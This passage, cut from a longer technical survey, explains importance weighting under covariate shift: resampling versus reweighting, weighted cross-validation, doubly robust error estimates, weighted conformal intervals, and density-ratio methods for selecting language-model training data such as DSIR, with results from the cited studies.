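At that cut-off, the heavily weighted example's margin is only 25^(1/3) ≈ 2.9 times the other's. Making it 25 times as large would take a weight of 25³, or 15,625. The same cube root appears in a theorem by Wang and colleagues about two clusters of points with many more input variables than examples. If one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, they recommend a weight near τ³ for the rarer class. Under their conditions, the test error can then shrink to zero, while severe imbalance leaves the maximum-margin classifier with an error of at least 1/8. Cubed weights don't give an unbiased estimate of target risk, so they are suitable only for training.

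Their experiments used images of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10:1, and a set of celebrity photographs with four groups defined by hair colour and sex, the smallest with 33 images. They trained networks from ten random starts until the networks fitted every label. The new loss with weights was significantly more accurate than weighted cross-entropy on both data sets, by up to 9 percentage points. They raised the weights only to the powers 1.5 and 2, because higher powers made training unstable.

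These comparisons depend heavily on tuning. On cats and dogs, a competing loss reached 58.6% accuracy with settings from its published range. A wider search raised its accuracy by 10 points, to 2 points above the new loss.

### Resampling instead of weighting

Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from one example or a small batch. With weighting, rare examples cause very large steps when they appear. With resampling, the analyst draws examples in proportion to their weights and then counts them equally. Both methods give the same average step, but the variance of the steps can differ greatly. In the age example, if individual gradients are equally large in all groups, weighting makes the average squared gradient 13 times as large as resampling does.

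An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that the choice between reweighting and resampling can affect where training ends. In one example, the loss has two minima, and the better one suits a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Their stability condition implies that weighted training stays near the better minimum only for step sizes up to 0.33, compared with 2 for resampling. At a step size of 0.5, their weighted run soon moved to the worse minimum.

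They also compared the methods on bank marketing records with about eight refusals for every acceptance. After five epochs, the average area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with resampling. On house prices, resampling reduced the squared error by 23%, compared with 10 to 13% for weighting. The sampling imbalance in both tests depended on the outcome, so neither tested covariate shift.

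Drawing rare examples repeatedly in effect copies them, which leaves the maximum-margin separator unchanged. This makes training steadier but should not prevent fading in the long run. Discarding common examples can prevent it, because that changes which points the network has to fit. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class had a lasting effect on predictions, and that class weights did not undo this effect. Wang and colleagues found that discarding common examples worked well with ordinary cross-entropy.

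To match the hospital's age mix without repeating anyone, the clinic could train on at most 40 of its 1,000 patients: all 20 aged 65 or over, 12 aged 40 to 64 and 8 under 40.

### Estimating weights and features together

*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) addresses the difficulty of estimating weights for complex inputs such as images. A trained network can reduce an image to useful features, but training the network correctly requires the weights. Features from a network trained without weights are biased towards the source.

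Their method, dynamic importance weighting, updates both during training. For each small batch, it

1. passes source and target examples through the current network;
2. uses kernel mean matching on the network's hidden features or loss values to find weights for the source examples;
3. updates the network with the weighted loss.

Under covariate shift, the version with hidden features needs only unlabelled target inputs. Matching loss values requires target labels.

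In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues tested the loss-value version on label noise and class imbalance. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels corrupted and 1,000 correctly labelled images for matching, accuracy was 80.4% with dynamic weights, 76.4% with weights based on a fixed pretrained network and 44.3% with kernel mean matching on the raw images. Label noise is the opposite of covariate shift because it changes the relation between inputs and labels. The method probably helped mainly by giving mislabelled images little or no weight.

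The gains were smaller under class imbalance. On clothing images with a 200:1 ratio between common and rare classes, accuracy was 79.1% without weights, 80.2% with the true weights and 81.4% with dynamic weights. Results varied by 1 to 2 points between runs. At 100:1, using the true weights was no better than using no weights, which is consistent with fading.

The method of Jiao and colleagues keeps the learned features fixed and still performs well, which suggests that the features do not always need updating under covariate shift.

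### How far the evidence applies to covariate shift

Most of these experiments weighted classes or groups, but some of the results should also apply to input weights. An input's weight is the average label weight of the source cases with that input. A clear photograph of a cat has only one plausible label, so its input weight and label weight are almost equal. The fading that Byrd and Lipton observed should therefore also occur when the input distribution changes because cats become more common. Their experiments provide less evidence about shifts within a class, such as from indoor to outdoor photographs, although the mechanism does not depend on why an example has a large weight.

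Fading also does no harm if the network has already learned the correct labeling rule for the target, as the argument that large models are approximately well-specified suggests. It is a problem when networks that fit the source labels make different predictions on the target.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, tried to test covariate shift directly. The task was to tell animals from vehicles after a change in the proportions of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks. Validation accuracy was about 50% with or without weights, and even without a shift. The network had not learned to tell animals from vehicles, so the test doesn't show whether weighting helps. Vo also repeated the experiment with cats and dogs, using three random starts, and again found that the effect of class weights faded and that L2 regularization, but not dropout,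 partly restored it.

Vo used essentially the same small network as Byrd and Lipton, so the replication adds little evidence about current architectures. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment is closer to current language models, but it too tested only class weights, and BERT is much smaller than today's largest models. An analyst who fine-tunes a large model should therefore compare weighted and unweighted versions at several stopping times instead of assuming that the weights will fade or that they will help.

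## Choosing models and estimating deployment error with weighted validation

An analyst choosing between weighted and unweighted models, or among penalties or stopping times, has to compare their error on the target distribution. If only the source data have labels, the analyst has to weight the validation losses to estimate that error, even if training does not need weights.

### Why ordinary cross-validation favours the source

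Ordinary cross-validation averages a model's errors on held-out source data, so it estimates source risk. In the age example, it would favour the first model, which has a source error of 6.4% compared with 8.6% for the second, although the second is better for the hospital.

The same reversal appears in a simulation by Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. The label is 1 + x + 0.5x² plus noise that grows with x, and large values of x are more common in the target than in the source. They fitted a correct model and a straight line, each with and without weights. The table gives average squared errors over 10,000 runs:

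| Model | True target error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, trained without weights | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Correct, trained with weights | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Line, trained without weights | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Line, trained with weights | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

Of the two lines, the one that does worse on the target has the lower unweighted error estimate. The model in the first row is the best of the four and needed no weights in training, but its unweighted error estimate is less than half the true value.

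Steingrimsson and colleagues also point out that estimating a model's error requires a stronger assumption than training it. Training a correct model of the average label only requires the average label at each input to be the same in both populations. Squared error also depends on how widely labels vary around that average. If the hospital's instruments were noisier than the clinic's, the predictions would still be right on average, but their squared error would be higher than the estimate from the clinic's labels.

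### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct the estimate by weighting the held-out losses:

1. Divide the labelled source examples into k parts.
2. Train a candidate on all parts but one, with or without weights.
3. Multiply each loss on the remaining part by w(x) and take the average.
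4. Repeat this for every part and average the k results.

The analyst does this for each candidate and chooses the one with the lowest result.

The proof that the estimate is nearly unbiased is simplest when each part contains one example. Example j is drawn from the source independently of the model trained without it. By the identity behind importance weighting, the weighted loss on example j therefore equals that model's target risk on average. Averaging over all possible training samples gives the expected target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The estimate is only nearly unbiased because the final model trains on all n.

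The proof holds for any loss, model and training method, whereas earlier criteria such as Shimodaira's were limited to particular ones. It assumes covariate shift, overlap and exact weights. Sugiyama and colleagues add that an unbiased estimate can still lead to a poor choice of model if its variance is high.

They tested the method by using it to choose Shimodaira's exponent for the training weights. In one simulation, the model was a line fitted to 150 points on a curve. In the other, it was a linear classifier trained on 500 points. The average test errors over 1,000 runs were:

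| Exponent chosen by | Regression, squared error | Classification, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The test error itself | 0.069 | 9.0% |
| Weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 10.8% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 13.2% |

In the regression test, the weights reduced the effective sample size from 150 to about 10. Weighted cross-validation still led to a good choice because the candidate models differed so much.

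The differences were much smaller on real data from brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through electrical signals recorded from the scalp. These signals drift between sessions, so a classifier trained in one session receives different inputs in the next. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 data sets from five people and estimated the weights by fitting normal distributions to between two and six features. The average error rate was 19.6% without weights, 19.1% with the exponent chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 18.9% with weighted cross-validation. The best exponent in hindsight gave 18.2%.

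Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three data sets and tied on the other 11. Each of the three had 112 test trials, so the gains of 0.6 to 1.3 points amount to about one trial each. This is weak evidence that weighted validation improves model choice in practice. The main support for it comes from the proof and the simulations.

### What a few target labels are worth

In the age example, the weighted loss of a clinic patient has a variance of 3.77. With 1,000 validation patients, the weighted estimate of the 19% error rate has a standard error of √(3.77/1,000), or 6.1 percentage points. The unweighted loss of a random hospital patient has a variance of 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154, so about 41 labelled hospital patients would give the same precision.

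Estimating the error from those 41 labels would also require no weights and no assumption that the label rule is fixed. A hospital that can confirm a few dozen diagnoses should therefore do so before refining the weights.

The hospital can do better still by combining the two sources. If it labels 41 patients aged 65 or over, pools them with the clinic's 20 in that age group, and uses the clinic's data for the younger groups, the standard error falls to about 3.0 points. This again assumes that the label rule is the same in both places.

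Choosing between models can be easier than estimating their errors, because mistakes that both models make cancel out in the comparison. Suppose that the second model makes mistakes on the oldest patients only where the first does too, and that the first makes mistakes on the youngest only where the second does too. With 1,000 clinic patients, weighted validation then picks the wrong model only if the sample contains none of the oldest patients on whom the two disagree, which has a probability of about 14%. This probability would be higher if the models made unrelated mistakes.

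*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that target labels, if they exist, are often better used for training than for choosing a model. The argument has some force here, because 41 random hospital patients would include about 20 aged 65 or over, as many as the clinic has. However, the analyst needs labels kept out of training to check whether the model works at the hospital. Cross-validation over the target labels lets the analyst use them for both training and checking.

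### Control variates and deep embedded validation

Without target labels, the analyst can still make the weighted estimate less noisy. A control variate is a second quantity whose true average the analyst knows and whose random errors are correlated with those of the estimate. The weights themselves can serve, because their true average is 1. The corrected estimate is

(average of wL) + η · (average of w − 1), with η = −Cov(wL, w)/Var(w)

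In the age example, η is −0.30. Suppose the validation sample happens to contain 25 patients aged 65 or over instead of 20, and 795 under 40 instead of 800. The average weight is then 1.124, and the uncorrected estimate is 22.7%. The correction subtracts 0.30 × 0.124, or 3.7 points, which brings the estimate back to 19.0%.

The correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between wL and w. Here it lowers the standard error from 6.1 to 5.2 points. Self-normalization is simpler and gives 5.3.

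Deep embedded validation, developed by You and colleagues, combines this correction with different weights, which come from a domain classifier trained on each candidate network's learned features instead of the raw inputs. Many networks for this problem learn features that make source and target look alike, so weights based on those features vary less.

They compared selection rules on image tasks. The table gives the target accuracy of the selected model, averaged over classes for the first task and over transfer directions for the others:

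| Task | Source error | Weighted validation, fixed features | Deep embedded validation | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated to real images | 66.4% | 54.7% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Office objects from three image sources | 82.6% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| Digits from three collections | 85.2% | – | 94.2% | 94.5% |

In the first task, weights based on the features of a pretrained network led to a worse choice than ignoring the shift. You et al. attribute this to how much those features differ between source and target. Deep embedded validation without the control variate reached 70.2% on this task, so most of its advantage came from the learned features.

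Deep embedded validation gives an unbiased estimate only if the labels have the same distribution given the model's features in both populations. This condition can fail even when the covariate shift assumption holds for the original inputs. In Johansson and colleagues' example with two measurements, the first has the same distribution in both populations. For a model that uses only this measurement, every weight would be 1, and the method would estimate an error of 0% when the true error is 100%. The risk is greatest for networks trained to make source and target look alike, which the method was designed to evaluate.

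Another rule that needs no target labels chooses the model with the lowest average entropy on target inputs, meaning the most confident predictions. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) describes this rule alongside weighted cross-validation and deep embedded validation. Confidence alone is a poor guide, since a model that assigns every patient a 100% probability of being healthy has zero entropy. The paper also notes that several earlier studies used target labels to find and report the best accuracy reached during training, so an analyst without those labels is unlikely to match their figures.

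### Adding a model of the loss

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, add a second model, ĥ(x), which predicts the loss at each input. The analyst fits it to labelled source data and averages its predictions over the target inputs. A weighted average of its errors on the source then corrects the result:

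(1/n_T) · Σⱼ ĥ(zⱼ) + (1/n_S) · Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) · (Lᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ))

This estimate is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the target risk if either the loss model or the weights are correct. If the loss model is correct, its errors average zero at every input, so the estimate converges to the target risk even with wrong weights. If the weights are correct, the second term cancels the loss model's average error on the target.

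In the age example, suppose the loss model wrongly predicts a 10% error rate for everyone, or the weight of the oldest group is 10 instead of 25:

| | Correct loss model | Wrong loss model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 19% | 19% |
| Wrong weights | 19% | 13% |

When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples. The analyst can therefore fit both models with flexible machine learning methods and cross-fitting. Weighting alone does not allow this, because its error shrinks only as fast as the error in the estimated weights.

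Morrison and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with ten inputs. The unweighted estimate was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when only one model omitted the squared terms, but biased when both did. When both models were flexible, its bias was about 1%.

They also estimated how well a lung cancer model from a large screening trial would perform among all Americans eligible for screening. The target sample was 189 survey participants with no recorded outcomes. The estimated squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.052 with weights and 0.049 with the doubly robust method, and the weighted estimate's standard error was 12% larger than the doubly robust one's. Using the loss model alone gave the smallest standard error, but that estimate relies entirely on the loss model being correct.

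A doubly robust estimate cannot replace missing data. In the age example, the standard error is 5.2 points even with exact weights and a perfect loss model, because the individual outcomes of about 20 older patients are still the main source of noise.

Weighted validation also assumes a fixed label rule. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) propose recalculating the target error under a range of departures from that assumption. For a yes-or-no label such as disease, each departure multiplies the odds of disease by some factor. Doubling the odds, for example, raises a 20% risk to 33%. The analyst can then report how large the factor must be to change the decision.

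### Separate weights for training and validation

If training and validation use the same estimated weights, errors in those weights affect both in the same direction. Suppose an estimate gives the oldest group a weight of 2 instead of 25. Weighted training and weighted validation then both give these patients little influence. The first model scores better than the second, and the mistake can't be detected from the validation results.

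Steingrimsson and colleagues therefore recommend splitting both the source and the target data, and estimating one set of weights on the training half and another on the test half. The test weights then also reflect the makeup of the test sample. If the training half has 5 patients aged 65 or over among 500 instead of the expected 10, the estimated weight for this group is 50. Using that weight on a test half with 10 such patients gives an error estimate of 22.7%, even after rescaling, whereas weights estimated on the test half give 19%.

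Splitting the data makes the random errors in the two sets of weights independent but does not remove systematic error. Two logistic regressions that both omit a needed x² term will misestimate the same weights. Using a different method for the second set of weights, such as uLSIF if the first set came from a domain classifier, offers some protection.

### Prediction intervals under shift

An estimated error rate describes the model's average performance, but a doctor may want to know how far off a single prediction could be. Conformal prediction answers this with an interval around each prediction. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapt it by adding weights. For 90% intervals, the simplest version works as follows:

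1. Train the model on one part of the source data.
2. Record the absolute error of its prediction for each example in another part, the calibration set.
3. For a new input x, give each of these errors the weight w(xᵢ), and add an infinite error with weight w(x).
4. Find the smallest q such that errors up to q carry at least 90% of the total weight. The interval is the prediction plus or minus q.

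The infinite error stands for the new case, whose error is unknown. If the weights are exact and overlap holds, the interval contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%, for any sample size and any model. The weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the same procedure handles label shift if label weights replace input weights.

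Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and its errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points for patients under 40, 0 to 20 for those aged 40 to 64, and 0 to 40 for those 65 and over. With a large calibration set, the unweighted method gives intervals of ±10.5 points, which cover 90% of clinic patients but only 49% of hospital patients. The weighted method gives intervals of ±32 points, which cover 90% of hospital patients. That 90% is an average over all hospital patients, and coverage in the oldest group is only 80%.

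Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift in two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, the nominal 90% intervals covered 82.2% of shifted cases without weights, 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with weights from a domain classifier. With weights, coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size under weighting fully explained the difference.

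If an input never occurs in the source, its weight is infinite, so the added error carries all the weight and the interval is infinitely wide. The interval is also infinite whenever the new case carries more than 10% of the total weight. With 100 clinic patients for calibration, a patient aged 65 or over typically carries 25/(100 + 25) = 20%, so the method gives no finite interval for anyone in that group. A finite interval would require about 225 calibration patients. A doctor can't use an infinite interval, but it correctly indicates that the clinic has too little data on such patients.

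Estimated weights can hide this warning. In the wing experiment, a random forest sometimes estimated a 100% probability that a case came from the target, which would give that case an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues capped these probabilities at 99%. Capping avoids numerical problems, but it can also give a case outside the source distribution a finite interval that no theorem supports.

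The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set could have much lower coverage for as long as it uses that set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) runs the weighted method at a higher nominal level so that the guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set. It compares this with two alternatives, including one that randomly discards source cases to match the target, and works out when each gives the narrowest valid intervals.

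The paper also shows why a guarantee based only on the largest weight can be too conservative. In one example, the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 1/21 of its actual size. But because the weights average 1, fewer than 1 in 1,000 source cases can lie in that region.

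## Selecting language model training data by importance resampling

Developers can also use density ratios to choose which data a model trains on. They train language models to predict the next word of a text, and they often have far more text than they can use. Suppose they have a huge raw corpus, which is the source, and a small target set of the texts they care about, such as clinical notes. They want to choose k raw documents that together resemble the target. They make this selection once, before training, unlike the resampling of examples during training.

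Each document contains its own labels, because the words to predict are part of the text. Exact weights for whole documents would therefore correct inputs and labels together, without assuming that the relation between them stays fixed. But almost every document is unique, so nobody can estimate such weights. Practical methods compute weights from simpler features, such as word counts. They make a similar assumption, that documents with the same features are distributed the same way in the raw corpus and in the target.

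### A density ratio per word

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted training text for machine translation in a particular domain. They trained one small language model on target text and another on a random sample of the raw corpus. They then scored each raw sentence s by the difference between its cross-entropies under the two models. Cross-entropy is minus the average log probability per word, so the score is

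H_T(s) − H_S(s) = −(1/length of s) · log [P_T(s) / P_S(s)]

This score is the negative log density ratio divided by the number of words. Sentences with low scores are much more likely under the target model than under the raw one, and Moore and Lewis kept the sentences that scored below a cut-off.

Dividing the log ratio by length was essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, so selecting on it would have favoured very short sentences. After the division, the correlation was 0.04. In a test, selecting on the undivided log ratio did not do significantly better than random selection.

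Their target was the proceedings of the European Parliament, and their raw corpus had 3.4 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks). They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on the whole corpus had a perplexity of 135 on new proceedings. Selecting sentences by their probability under the target model alone lowered it to 124, using 36% of the corpus. Selecting them by cross-entropy difference lowered it to 101, using less than 7%.

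*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017), as quoted on Ohio State University's seminar page *Clippers 10/13*, objects that if the two collections come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method cannot rank the sentences. This is a problem when taking the best-scoring sentences, but not when sampling by weight, because equal weights correctly produce a random sample.

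### The classifier behind GPT-3

For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the developers trained a classifier to distinguish formal text, such as Wikipedia and books, from web text. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, describe the selection rule. A document with classifier score f stays if f > 1 − β, where β is a random draw from a Pareto distribution with shape 9. In the version of that distribution that starts at zero, the chance of keeping a document is (2 − f)⁻⁹:

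| Classifier score f | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping the document | 2.6% | 42% | 91% |
| Odds f/(1 − f) | 1 | 9 | 99 |

If the classifier is calibrated, its odds are proportional to the density ratio. As the score rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the odds increase elevenfold, but the chance of keeping the document only about doubles. The random threshold adds variety, but the mix of selected documents differs from the target's.

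### DSIR step by step

Xie and colleagues' own method, Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), aims for the target's mix directly:

1. List every word of a text and every pair of neighbouring words (its unigrams and bigrams, or n-grams).
2. Assign each n-gram to one of 10,000 buckets with a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters items as if at random, and count the n-grams in each bucket.
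3. Estimate each bucket's frequency in the target and in the raw corpus by counting. These frequencies define two bag-of-words models, which treat every n-gram as an independent draw.
4. For each n-gram in the text, divide its bucket's target frequency by its raw frequency, and multiply these ratios to get the text's weight.
5. Draw k texts without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

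Suppose the target is a set of clinical notes and a raw document consists of the words "patient denies pain". With invented frequencies per 100,000 n-grams, the calculation is:

| N-gram | Bucket's target frequency | Bucket's raw frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| denies | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| pain | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| patient denies | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| denies pain | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |

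The weight is 8 × 3 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 180, and its logarithm is 5.19. The two pairs have ratios close to 1 because each shares its bucket with many unrelated n-grams, so the ratios understate how typical the pairs are of clinical notes.

For the last step, Xie and colleagues use the Gumbel top-k trick. They draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each text, add −log(−log u) to its log weight, and keep the k texts with the highest totals. If u is 0.5 for this document, its total is 5.19 + 0.37 = 5.56. This gives the same distribution as drawing texts one at a time in proportion to their weights, but the computer can score all the texts in parallel. With 96 processor cores, DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, in 4.5 hours.

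### Why sample instead of taking the highest weights

Xie and colleagues compare selecting the highest-weighted examples with sampling by weight, using a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a target of fair flips. Tails have the larger weight, so taking the ten flips with the highest weights gives ten tails. Sampling ten flips by weight gave 44% heads on average from 100 raw flips and 50% from 500.

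The two approaches differ less for longer texts than in the coin example. A passage of 128 words has 255 n-grams. If two passages of this length differ by 0.1 in their average log ratio per n-gram, their log weights differ by 25.5, and the random term reverses their order only about once in 100 billion draws. Sampling therefore changes the selection only among passages with nearly equal weights.

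### How many documents can match the target

Sampling without replacement can select each raw document only once, which limits how many documents can match the target mix. If 20 of 1,000 raw documents are clinical notes and the target is half notes, at most 40 documents can be selected in that proportion, just as the clinic could match the hospital's age mix with at most 40 of its 1,000 patients. In a selection of 100, notes can make up at most 20%. Sampling with replacement could restore the 50% share, but each note would appear 2.5 times on average.

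In general, the limit is the number of raw documents divided by the largest weight, here 1,000/25. This is the overlap problem again, but now it depends on how many documents are selected. Xie and colleagues selected about 100 million passages from 1.7 billion in one experiment, so the largest weight could be at most about 17. Even the three-word document above has a weight of 180. A real selection therefore moves closer to the target's word frequencies without matching them.

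### The original experiments

Xie and colleagues first selected text for eight classification tasks on computer science papers, biomedical papers, news and reviews. For each task, they used the unlabelled task inputs as the target and selected 25 million passages from the Pile. They continued training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the selection and then fine-tuned it on the task. The scores are averages of F1, which combines precision and recall, over tasks and five random seeds:

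| Training text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 82.20 |
| Random selection | 82.58 |
| Classifier with the random threshold | 82.88 |
| Manual curation by domain | 83.46 |
| Highest classifier scores | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

Results varied widely across seeds on some tasks, including a news task where the standard deviation was 4.5 points for DSIR and 8.3 for selection by highest classifier score. If errors are independent across tasks, DSIR's average has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Its 1.2-point lead over random selection is then about 2.5 standard errors, but its leads over manual curation and selection by highest classifier score are well within the noise. DSIR's main practical advantage was that it matched manual curation without anyone having to assemble the collections.

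The choice of target task affected performance more than the choice between the better selection methods. When Xie and colleagues trained on text selected for the least suitable of the eight tasks, F1 fell by 6% on average, and by 30% on the news task.

They also proposed a way to judge a selection without training a model. KL reduction is

KL(target ‖ random selection) − KL(target ‖ selected text)

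computed from the frequencies of the hashed n-grams. It measures how much closer the selection is to the target than a random one. Across eight selection methods, its correlation with average F1 was 0.82. With only eight points, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.97, so the measure can expose a poor selection but not reliably rank good ones.

In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target, and tested them on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks. DSIR averaged 82.3%, compared with 80.2% for random selection and 79.9% for the classifier with the random threshold. Two tasks with widely varying scores account for three quarters of the gain over random selection. DSIR also used a filter that removed very short and repetitive passages, while random selection drew on the unfiltered Pile. The filter cannot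 explain the whole gain, because the classifier used it too and did no better than random selection.

Selecting the examples with the highest DSIR weights instead of sampling gave 81.4%. Sampling did better on four of the eight tasks and worse on the other four, which is weak evidence that it helps on long texts.

More complex features have not clearly improved the method. Xie and colleagues replaced the n-grams with features from a neural network and also got 81.4%. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) combined both kinds of features and found that plain DSIR was better on most tasks.

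### Why a flexible model still benefits

The mix of training data matters even for a large language model that can learn both clinical notes and shopping pages, because developers can train on only a limited number of tokens. It would matter little with a well-specified model and plenty of data. Suppose the raw corpus has a trillion tokens, 2% of them from clinical notes, and the developers can train on 40 billion. A random selection would contain 0.8 billion tokens of clinical notes, compared with 20 billion in a selection that is half notes. Weighting the loss would not reduce the computation spent on less relevant documents, because a document with a weight of 0.01 takes as much computation as one with a weight of 25.

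If the budget is the reason to select data, selection should become less strict as the budget grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports this with more than 500 trained models. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), represents documents and benchmark questions as vectors and prefers documents close to some question. It worked best to keep the top 3% of the corpus at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about 10% at 10²² and 30% at 10²³. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest models behind the trend used 6 × 10²¹ operations.

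Selection still helps at moderately large scales. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model in a language it had seen little of, and selected text gave better results than five times as many unfiltered tokens. The gains were less consistent for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, which does not fit the idea that smaller models always need stricter selection.

### Similar text and useful text

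A document can resemble the target without helping a model perform the target task. Word frequencies capture topic and style, but they may miss the skill the task requires, such as answering questions about a passage. A document may also contain only what the model has already learned.

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) tested this by selecting web text for four tasks and training 125-million-parameter models on each selection. DSIR and a similarity classifier did not consistently beat random selection, and they matched the best method only on a passage-completion task. For a reading task based on Wikipedia, both selected encyclopedic prose, while the more successful selection often contained questions and answers in a different format from the task's.

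Their own method estimates how each document affects the trained model. It approximates the loss on a target example by a sum with one coefficient for each training document, averages each document's coefficients over the target examples, and keeps the k documents with the lowest averages. On a varied set of test tasks, models trained on this selection did as well as models trained on random data with twice the computation. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Because the method adds the coefficients, it ignores redundancy and gives the second of two near-identical documents as much credit as the first.

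*OPUS* (2026) instead selects data at every training step. GPT-2 XL, a model design from 2019, reached the same validation loss with 17 billion selected tokens as with 60 billion random ones. These counts include only tokens used to update the model, so they leave out the computation needed to score the candidates.

Perplexity takes less compute to calculate, but it may not identify useful documents. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that, for code models, samples with low and high perplexity differed little in estimated influence.

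### Comparisons at larger scale

Quality classifiers have remained common, but with different examples of good text. The DCLM classifier learns from Reddit explanations and examples of instruction following, which its developers chose by testing candidates against benchmarks. *AutoData* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. The BETR study compared several targets, using its own ranking method to select training text for models with 7 billion parameters:

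| Target of the selection | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No selection | 56.0 |
| GitHub code | 52.3 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| DCLM's examples of good text | 60.2 |
| Maths questions | 60.4 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Selecting text similar to Wikipedia did no better here than not selecting at all. Wikipedia was part of the target for GPT-3 and for DSIR's GLUE experiment.

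In the same study, a classifier trained to separate benchmark questions from web text was 99.5% accurate, but training on the text it selected gave a score of only 59.7. A classifier trained to predict which documents ranked in BETR's top tenth was only 75.6% accurate, but training on its selections gave 62.3. Benchmark questions and web text are so easy to separate that the features that separate them may have little to do with which web documents are useful.

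Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared DSIR with newer methods by training models from scratch on 70 billion tokens. Their UCE-filter removes the documents whose removal brings the corpus's word frequencies closest to the target's. This is essentially a rule from 2000 that Moore and Lewis had tested as a competitor to theirs, with a perplexity of 111 against 101. For models with 3.3 billion parameters and text from the DCLM corpus, the average accuracies were:

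| Selection method | Seven target benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| DSIR | 63.0% | 46.2% |
| DSIR with log ratios averaged per n-gram | 65.5% | 48.2% |
| BETR | 65.5% | 43.7% |
| UCE-filter | 66.3% | 49.6% |

DSIR's poor result on the target benchmarks comes largely from the length problem that Moore and Lewis described. The average log ratio over raw text is negative. If it is −0.1 per n-gram, a typical document with 100 n-grams has a log weight of −10 and one with 1,000 has −100, so DSIR strongly prefers short documents. It needed about 300 million of them to fill the budget. Averaging the log ratios instead of summing them recovered most of the lost accuracy, although Kim and colleagues ran this version with only one training seed.

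Xie and colleagues largely avoided the problem in the original experiments because they had cut the Pile into passages of similar length. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against applying DSIR's formula to whole documents, but weaker evidence against importance resampling itself.

Kim and colleagues also tried the UCE-filter on the web portion of the training data for a model with 30 billion parameters. After 200 billion tokens, the model scored 74.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 75.6% after 2 trillion tokens of the unfiltered mixture. On a harder version of the test, the scores were almost equal. Kim and colleagues report no run with 200 billion unfiltered tokens, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

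Selecting data for a target can improve performance on it but worsen performance on other tasks. With 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, a model trained on data that BETR selected for the ten test benchmarks scored 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on data chosen by the DCLM classifier. On 39 other benchmarks, the BETR model scored 44.2% and the DCLM model 46.3%. When Kim and colleagues used the UCE-filter to select data for three other benchmarks, accuracy on the original seven fell to 61.3%, lower than with randomly selected data.

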